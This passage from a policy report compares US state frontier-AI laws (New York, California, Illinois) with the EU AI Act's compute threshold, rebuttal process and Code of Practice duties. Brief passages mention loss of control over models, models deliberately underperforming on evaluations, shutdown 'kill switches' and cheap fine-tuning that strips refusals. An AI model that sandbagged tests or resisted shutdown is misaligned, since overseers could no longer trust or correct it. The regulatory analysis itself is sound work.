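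New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. New York also requires large developers to get the state's agreement to send summaries of internal-use risks less often than every three months, while California lets them set any reasonable schedule.

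The act's biggest addition is a regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, joined in September as deputy director.

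Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when something material changes. It does not have to cover the model's dangers. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of a percent of revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer.

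The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list could be more useful than the statements themselves, because rivals and researchers will see which companies report being over the threshold and can ask about any that are missing. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act a week later.

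New York's law is weaker than California's in that it has no section protecting employees who report dangers. Spangler reports that James's office has separately publicized a portal for whistleblowers at technology companies.

### What the new office could require

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, though it is much narrower over developers' conduct than over information. The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include having developers provide information after an incident and send their frameworks to the office.

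The office could probably use this power to require a developer to write out most of a safety case. It might ask why a set of biology tests supports the conclusion that a model is safe, how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, how much risk the developer thinks remains, and why it released the model despite that risk. California's legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but New York's office may be able to introduce one without new legislation.

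A company could object that the act says the office "may consider" such requirements, not that it may impose them. The office could reasonably reply that the preceding sentence gives it a general power to make rules. It is less clear whether the office could insist on unredacted documents, because the act allows developers to redact what they publish but has no matching rule for what they send to the office.

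The office almost certainly could not decide whether the developer's argument was good enough. The act does not let it define a dangerous level of capability, choose the tests, limit residual risk or delay a release. If a developer reported a one in 20 chance that its model would contribute to a catastrophe, the office could pass the report to the attorney general, who could seek penalties under the act only if the developer had broken its own framework, misled the public or failed to make a required filing.

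Hochul suggested in September that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reports. Under its current powers, the office could probably make developers report whether they can shut a model down and how they have tested this. Requiring them to build a switch would regulate the system itself, and would probably need a new law. The office can recommend such a law in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028.

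The penalties it can impose itself are also small. After a hearing, it can impose the $1,000 daily penalty and collect unpaid costs, but the attorney general must sue for the larger fines.

### Which questions moved to the developer

Applying the five questions to both versions shows how much of the final say over risk the amendment gave to developers.

| Question | June 2025 text | Amended act |
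|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | The legislature decides | The legislature decides |
| What level of capability is dangerous? | The developer decides, but a court can disagree | The developer decides |
| What evidence suffices? | The developer decides, but must keep records that let others repeat its tests | The developer decides and publishes a summary; the office may be able to ask for more |
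| How much residual risk is acceptable? | Less than an "unreasonable" amount, as a court judges it | The developer decides |
| Who decides on release, and who can check? | The developer decides, but a court can stop it | The developer decides; the state checks its documents and whether it kept to its framework |

Under both versions, the developer writes its own argument for releasing a model, and no state official has to approve the release. The amendment removed the possibility that a court would reject that argument. Under the original version, the developer's lawyers in the virus example would have had to persuade a judge that the remaining risk was reasonable. Under the amended act, they only have to show that the company did what its framework promised, which is easy if the framework promised little.

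Judges would have had as little precedent to follow as under SB 1047. But the prospect of defending a decision in court might have made companies more careful even if the state never sued. The amended act creates much less of that pressure.

### Why New York weakened the bill

When the Senate passed the bill in June 2025, Gounardes compared an AI model without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags (*Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). In December, the sponsors called the law nation-leading and complained that big technology firms had spent millions lobbying against it (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Andrews also attributes the changes to industry pressure, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

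Some opponents objected to the prohibition itself. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the June bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to determine what counted as an unreasonable risk. This overstates the attorney general's power, because a judge would have decided any case the attorney general brought. But the underlying worry was fair, because a company about to release a model would have had little way of knowing whether its risks would count as unreasonable, and the threat of a lawsuit might have delayed safe models.

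Hochul made a similar complaint about specificity. The legislature responded by deleting the unreasonable-risk standard, though it could have added a list of factors like SB 1047's or let the new office publish guidance on what makes a risk unreasonable. The amended act is clearer about what a developer must file but no more specific about how safe a model has to be.

She also cited consistency, saying the law would create "a unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lagged behind. Consistency is a good reason to share definitions and forms, since a company gains nothing from writing two frameworks, but it is a weaker reason to drop the prohibition. California does not require anyone to release a dangerous model, so a developer could easily have obeyed both states' laws.

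A better argument concerns the effect of such a prohibition outside New York. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which discusses the California and New York bills, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Their paper relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade between states. A company is unlikely to release a model everywhere except New York, so a New York judge who blocked a release might well have blocked it for the whole country.

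The harms the bill addressed could also cross state lines. A pathogen made with a model's help in Ohio could kill people in New York, and rules about how New Yorkers use AI would not prevent it. Whether the local benefit justifies the burden on other states depends mostly on how likely one thinks such a catastrophe is, and courts are not well placed to judge that.

The amended act has not satisfied the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When Hochul announced Gilman's appointment, a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. The word "conflicting" is harder to defend because New York copied California, but that does not address the objections of those who oppose any state regulating frontier models.

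### Illinois adds an independent audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed a third state law, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), on July 6, 2026. It uses the same triggers as California's law and the amended RAISE Act: 10^26 operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large one. It also has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten framework topics.

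The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed form that the Senate sent to the House, adopts New York's disclosure statement, which companies must renew every year, and its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The incident reports go to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act also includes California-style whistleblower protection and New York's maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

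*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of large developers. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act.

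The auditor's report covers whether the company substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and why, and how well its internal controls work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

An audit requirement would fill the largest gap in SB 53's first year. An auditor could have asked OpenAI for the risk tiers that the Midas Project could not find, and would have had to report a material failure.

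The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate, however. A company that sets its danger threshold too high still passes if it follows that threshold. The audit also covers only the section on frameworks, release reports and public statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor has no duty to look for incidents the company should have reported. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, so audits may strengthen the incentive to write vaguely. An early version of SB 53 would have had auditors identify passages too unclear to check, but Illinois did not adopt this.

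Illinois also goes further than California and New York in letting developers comply by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states allow this for some duties if the federal standard is equivalent. California and New York limit the option to incident reports, while Illinois can extend it to the whole act, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own.

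The Illinois law's disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit requirements a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states' laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

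*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a general standard such as unreasonable risk, which courts can apply to new technology without new legislation.

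A large developer will probably follow the strictest state's rule on each point. It can write one framework detailed enough for New York, report incidents to all three states within 72 hours, and from 2028 give them all the audit that only Illinois requires.

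## The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption and how a provider can contest it

Once training uses more than 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable in existence. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning the company behind the model can try to prove otherwise. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether the company has succeeded, and it can also extend the same duties to a model below the threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, the compute threshold is part of a definition, so anyone who trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations is a frontier developer, even if the model turns out to be weak.

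The rules are in Articles 51 and 52 of the act and in Annex XIII, a list of criteria. The Commission reproduces the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, on its pages *Article 51* and *Article 52*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), made what its preamble calls "targeted amendments" to the act but did not change either article. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

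### Two compute lines with different duties

The EU has a second, much lower compute threshold that helps to identify general-purpose models. The act defines these models by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text.

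| Training compute | What follows | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23, with one of the listed kinds of output | The model is probably general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. | Commission guidelines, which are not binding |
| Above 10^25 | The act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. | The AI Act itself |

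A "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere.

The lower figure comes from a passage in the act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission estimated that training eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 operations. It changed the figure after a public consultation because its earlier examples had included models that universities and research nonprofits built purely for research.

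The 10^23 threshold is only a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its training used 10^24 operations and it produces text. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

### The legal test in Article 51

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

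The 10^25 presumption is one way to prove the first condition, high-impact capabilities, but Article 51 doesn't limit that condition to models above the threshold. If a very efficient developer matched the leading models with only 8×10^24 operations, its model would, under the article's wording, immediately count as having systemic risk, without any decision by the Commission. But the Commission has yet to specify how to measure high-impact capabilities, and it currently treats only compute-based conditions as triggering the duty to notify. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed systemic-risk criteria among the work to set aside in 2026. For now, the developer would probably hear nothing from the Commission unless the Commission noticed its model.

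The definition is also relative, since the European Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as the best models improve. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. A model trained with 10^25 operations was close to the bar when legislators chose the figure in 2023, but by late 2026 a model trained with 1.2×10^25 is probably well behind the leaders.

### What counts toward the total

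The basic estimate of six operations per parameter per training token covers only part of the computation the EU counts. Providers must generally include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, whatever numerical precision the chips use.

| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
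| The training behind any existing weights that the provider builds into the model | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| | Training a larger "parent" model for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |

The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Take the model from the first section of this report, which has 100 billion parameters and used 9×10^24 operations in its main training run. Its developer uses a model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, then trains on the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the data adds 10^24 operations. Training on the 500 billion tokens kept adds 3×10^23, which brings the total to 1.03×10^25, just over the threshold. If generating the discarded tokens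 didn't count, the total would be 9.4×10^24.

If the developer put all the synthetic data online, the total might fall to 9.3×10^24 FLOP, because computation used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count. The Commission made this exception because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other data on the internet. That reason hardly applies to a developer that generated the data itself and knows exactly how much computation it used, so the Commission might refuse to apply the exception.

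The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider can't restart the count by renaming an updated model. If a company releases a model at 9×10^24 operations and later uses another 1.5×10^24 to improve it, the Commission would expect a notification. The company might object that the act's preamble mentions only computation used to enhance a model "prior to deployment", and no court has settled the point.

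### Distilled variants

Distilled models are harder to classify. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between one model and the next, so a small variant that a provider distills from its own classified model is probably part of the same model and has the same status. There is some doubt because the counting rules let the provider exclude the parent's training even when the Commission treats parent and variant as the same model. A provider could argue that its variant is a new model with a small compute total of its own.

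When a company distills another company's model, the total is usually low. Suppose it trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2×10^24 operations. If a rival's 400-billion-parameter model generated 1 trillion of those tokens, that adds another 8×10^23. The total is 2×10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold, however much computation went into training the rival's model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a special clause for distilled models, but the EU would have to designate this model individually.

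### Notifying the Commission before training ends

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they reach the threshold, because they reserve chips for large training runs long in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before a run begins. A provider that calculates on March 1 that its April run will use 2×10^25 operations has until March 15 to notify the Commission. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total during training.

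The notification has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. Two significant figures is more precision than the 30% margin of error justifies.

A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition.

### What a rebuttal has to show

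Under Article 52, the provider can argue when it submits its notification that, "exceptionally", its model doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. Its arguments must be well substantiated, and in the Commission's reading they must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising some doubt isn't enough.

A provider's most promising argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider has to compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, using benchmark results if the model exists and forecasts if it doesn't. Forecasts can come from scaling analyses, which use the scores of smaller models to predict those of a larger one. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools. It takes into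 account how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider whose model used 1.1×10^25 FLOP and has mediocre scores has a much better case than one whose model used 3×10^26.

A provider can instead concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the classification but not sufficient, because the act separately defines systemic risk as a risk that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission accepts that a highly capable model might, in exceptional cases, present no such risk. Realistic examples are hard to think of, though, because a model that matches the best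 in the world and is on sale in Europe will usually have wide reach or foreseeable ways of doing harm.

The Commission considers existing or planned mitigations unsuitable grounds for escaping classification, because the model still poses risks that somebody has to keep assessing and reducing. This makes sense because a provider that could escape the rules by promising strong filters would also escape the duty to maintain them, and nobody would be checking whether they still worked a year later. The provider can use the same filters to meet its duties after classification.

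Some measures that look like safeguards also change what a model can do. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns how to modify a virus. The Commission invites providers to describe how they selected their data, and this provider would have a better argument against the presumption than one whose model learned the virology but refuses to discuss it. The challenge would still probably fail if the model matched the leading models at everything else.

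A rebuttal is quite different from a safety case, because the provider usually has to show only that its model is less capable than the leading models. A provider could succeed even if its model gives real help to a terrorist, as long as other models are much more capable. The Commission could still designate the model later.

### While the provider waits for an answer

The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the provider is contesting the presumption, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the provider see the Commission's file and respond. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider receives the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave was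 wrong or incomplete.

Providers are supposed to send their arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts, when they have only forecasts. If a company expects a leading model, notifies without objecting, and then gets a disappointing one, Article 52 gives it no clear way to object later. The article provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated on the basis of Annex XIII. For the same reason, a model that was at the frontier in 2025 may keep its status long after better ones have overtaken it.

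### Designation below the line

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, which the Commission can also judge from cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
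- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The first two of these criteria, multiplied together, largely determine the third, training compute, although *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* counts only one criterion as connected to compute. An efficient small model would therefore score low on all three, and the case for designating it would depend on the remaining criteria. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

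*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that generates proteins, because of its unusual inputs and outputs and the help it could give with some stages of making a biological weapon. ESM3 used about 10^24 operations in training, which is a tenth of the EU threshold but ten times the reporting threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. It is the kind of small, specialized model that Newsom said SB 1047 would miss.

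The Commission would face two difficulties in designating ESM3. It can designate only general-purpose models, and its 10^23 FLOP criterion doesn't include proteins among the outputs, so it would first have to find ESM3 exceptionally versatile. It would then have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that is dangerous in one field may not meet that test, which legislators wrote with general ability in mind. If ESM3 falls outside the act's definitions, the power to designate leaves much of the problem of small models unsolved.

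After a designation, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait at least another six months before asking again.

### Modifying another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a significant change must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models and has to notify the Commission.

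For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, a third is 10^25. A company that doesn't know how many operations the model was trained with, and can't estimate it, has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24.

| Computation used in the modification | If the company knows the original figure | If it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10^24 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
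| 5×10^24 | Not a provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| 1.2×10^25 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk |

The middle row is odd because two companies could make the same change and have different duties. A company in that position has a strong reason to ask the original provider for the number, but the provider has no obvious reason to help.

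The rule also seems to leave a gap just below the EU threshold. Suppose a model was trained with 9×10^24 operations and another company modifies it using 2×10^24 more. The total is 1.1×10^25, but the second company isn't a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original provider had no part in the change and is still below the threshold, so apparently neither company has the heavier duties. If the second company had added 4×10^24, it would have become the provider of a model at 1.3×10^25, and the presumption would apply.

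The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of extra training data takes more computation on a larger model. It also reasoned that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller modifications, including those that remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computation. In the guidelines, the one-third threshold only indicates whether a change is significant, so a company that made a model much more dangerous with little computation might still count as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as the test itself, and most companies will probably rely on that.

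### Changing the figure

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. It can also add benchmarks. In California, only the legislature can change the figures in SB 53.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex that it planned to brief member states on an update in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.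 The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 consolidated text.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption from the 3×10^25 model, so its provider would no longer have to argue that the model is behind the frontier, and the Commission would not have to decide dozens of similar cases. The change makes sense if the aim is to identify the most advanced models, as the act's definition suggests, but less so if the concern is what a model can do, because a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2025 can still do so after a better one appears. Better training methods are even a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers get more capability from the same computation.

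### What has become public so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced any designation or rebuttal decision. Providers send their notifications through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so the public can't tell how many there have been or whether any provider has contested the presumption.

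Some of the silence is to be expected, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026, and the scientific panel had first met shortly before. In the preceding year, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, received information from providers and discussed their practices with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

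The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so the office must have a working idea of which companies those are. Until the Commission publishes the list, a company deciding whether to contest the presumption can't see which of its competitors' models the Commission has classified, or what evidence has persuaded it not to classify a model.

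## What the EU requires of a provider once a model is classified

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties but doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, under which each provider sets its own risk limits and justifies them to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to intervene if it finds the justification unconvincing.

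### The four duties in Article 55

In the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may arise from developing, selling or using the model;
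- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Suppose a provider finds that its model gives some help with pathogens, and adds a filter that blocks nine out of ten dangerous requests. The provider has mitigated the risk, but Article 55 provides no way to tell whether the remaining tenth is acceptable. It also doesn't expressly prohibit releasing a model that is too dangerous, which SB 1047 would have done.

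The EU's lawmakers expected technical standards to fill these gaps eventually. Once a European "harmonised standard" exists, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the act. Until then, providers can rely on an approved code of practice.

### The framework comes first

The Commission published the Code in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for providers whose models carry systemic risk.

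A provider that signs this chapter first writes a framework, much as large developers do in California. The framework describes how the provider assesses systemic risk, what limits it sets and which safeguards it would need at each risk level. The provider must also include a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

The framework also sets "trigger points", moments during development when the provider runs quick tests. The provider chooses these points and can tie them to a date or a stage of development instead of compute. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) wrongly describes them as FLOP thresholds that bring in further legal duties.

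### Finding and measuring the risks

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a large population.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promised risk tiers in the same four categories. This probably explains why OpenAI included manipulation, which SB 53 didn't require.

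The provider also has to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider risks such as discrimination, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. A signatory therefore has to ask whether biased hiring advice from its model could be a systemic risk.

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might happen and tests the model against them. The evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least as much skill as a plausible attacker would have. They must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly on a test. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

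The provider then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It can give these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". The AI Office can't easily compare estimates made in words, because two companies may mean quite different things by "moderate".

### The provider's own limits

For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It must also add a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing and people can get around safeguards.

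Suppose a provider gives people with no scientific training a set of laboratory tasks related to making a virus, and 10% succeed using only the internet. The provider decides that a model reaches the dangerous tier if 30% succeed with the model's help. It adds a margin of five percentage points, so it treats 25% or more as reaching the tier. If 27% succeed, the provider can release the model only after it puts that tier's safeguards in place and determines that the remaining risk is acceptable.

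A competitor might set the same tier at 50%. With an identical model and the same margin, it could proceed without those safeguards. Both companies would have followed the steps in the Code, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the competitor's tier was "appropriate". The Code doesn't give a number for deciding this. METR has published a template for these frameworks, based on the third draft of the Code, and labels its example tier as not prescribed by the Code.

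A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, but the EU still lets the provider write the criteria for when a risk is unacceptable.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

Before release, the provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. The report also includes the results of all relevant evaluations, how the evaluators ran and scored them, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

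This is very close to a safety case. It contains the reasoning that California's legislature dropped from SB 53's requirements, and a regulator can check whether the test results support the conclusion. The public sees much less, because the provider has to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The AI Office gets the framework containing the provider's criteria well before it gets the argument that applies them. A provider has to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If a provider notifies the Commission on March 15 and plans to release the model on September 30, it has to approve its framework by April 12, and the AI Office should have a copy by April 19.

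The Model Report is due on September 30, the day of the release. If the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, around October 21, but must promptly send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office doesn't have to approve either document, so customers may be using the model before any official has read the argument for its safety.

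Providers have to update the report whenever something seriously undermines their justification, such as an incident or a new ability. For their most capable models, they generally have to update it at least every six months.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified outside evaluators test the model. The outside evaluators can't depend on the provider financially or be under its control. The Code allows two exceptions.

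The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the provider must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. The older model must normally have gone through the full assessment. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published can also be used for comparison if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider might therefore compare a new model with one that no outsider has tested.

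The second exception applies when a provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception may matter more for the strongest models, because they aren't eligible for the first one and few outsiders are qualified to test them. The AI Office could reasonably ask how much the provider widened its safety margin to account for the uncertainty.

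After release, the provider must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It can't retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Incidents and security

The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm. Each deadline is counted from when the provider learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

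| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The list includes theft of a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt, a serious omission from SB 53. The July intrusion into Hugging Face also looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both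 accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

The provider decides which attackers its security must keep out, but these must include insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also name any other attackers it expects, which for a leading model would presumably include foreign intelligence services. A model less capable than one anyone can download is exempt, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

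### What the Code fixes and what it leaves to the provider

| Question | Fixed by the Code | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Four compulsory risks, and five broad areas in which to look for others | Which other systemic risks the model poses |
| What level of capability is dangerous? | Measurable tiers based on capability, with at least one the model hasn't reached | Where each tier begins |
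| What evidence suffices? | State-of-the-art tests that draw out the model's full abilities, normally with outside evaluators | Which tests to run, and which results put a model in a tier |
| How much residual risk is acceptable? | A safety margin and a written justification | The acceptance criteria and the size of the margin |
| Who decides on release, and who can check? | No release at a risk the provider finds unacceptable; the AI Office receives the reasons | Whether the model meets the criteria |

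Kyrychenko and colleagues find that AI rules in general give companies detailed structures for risk assessment but too little practical guidance on carrying it out. This fairly describes the right-hand column. But the Code requires much better evidence than SB 53, and a provider that ran only a few easy tests would struggle to claim that it had complied.

### Who has signed

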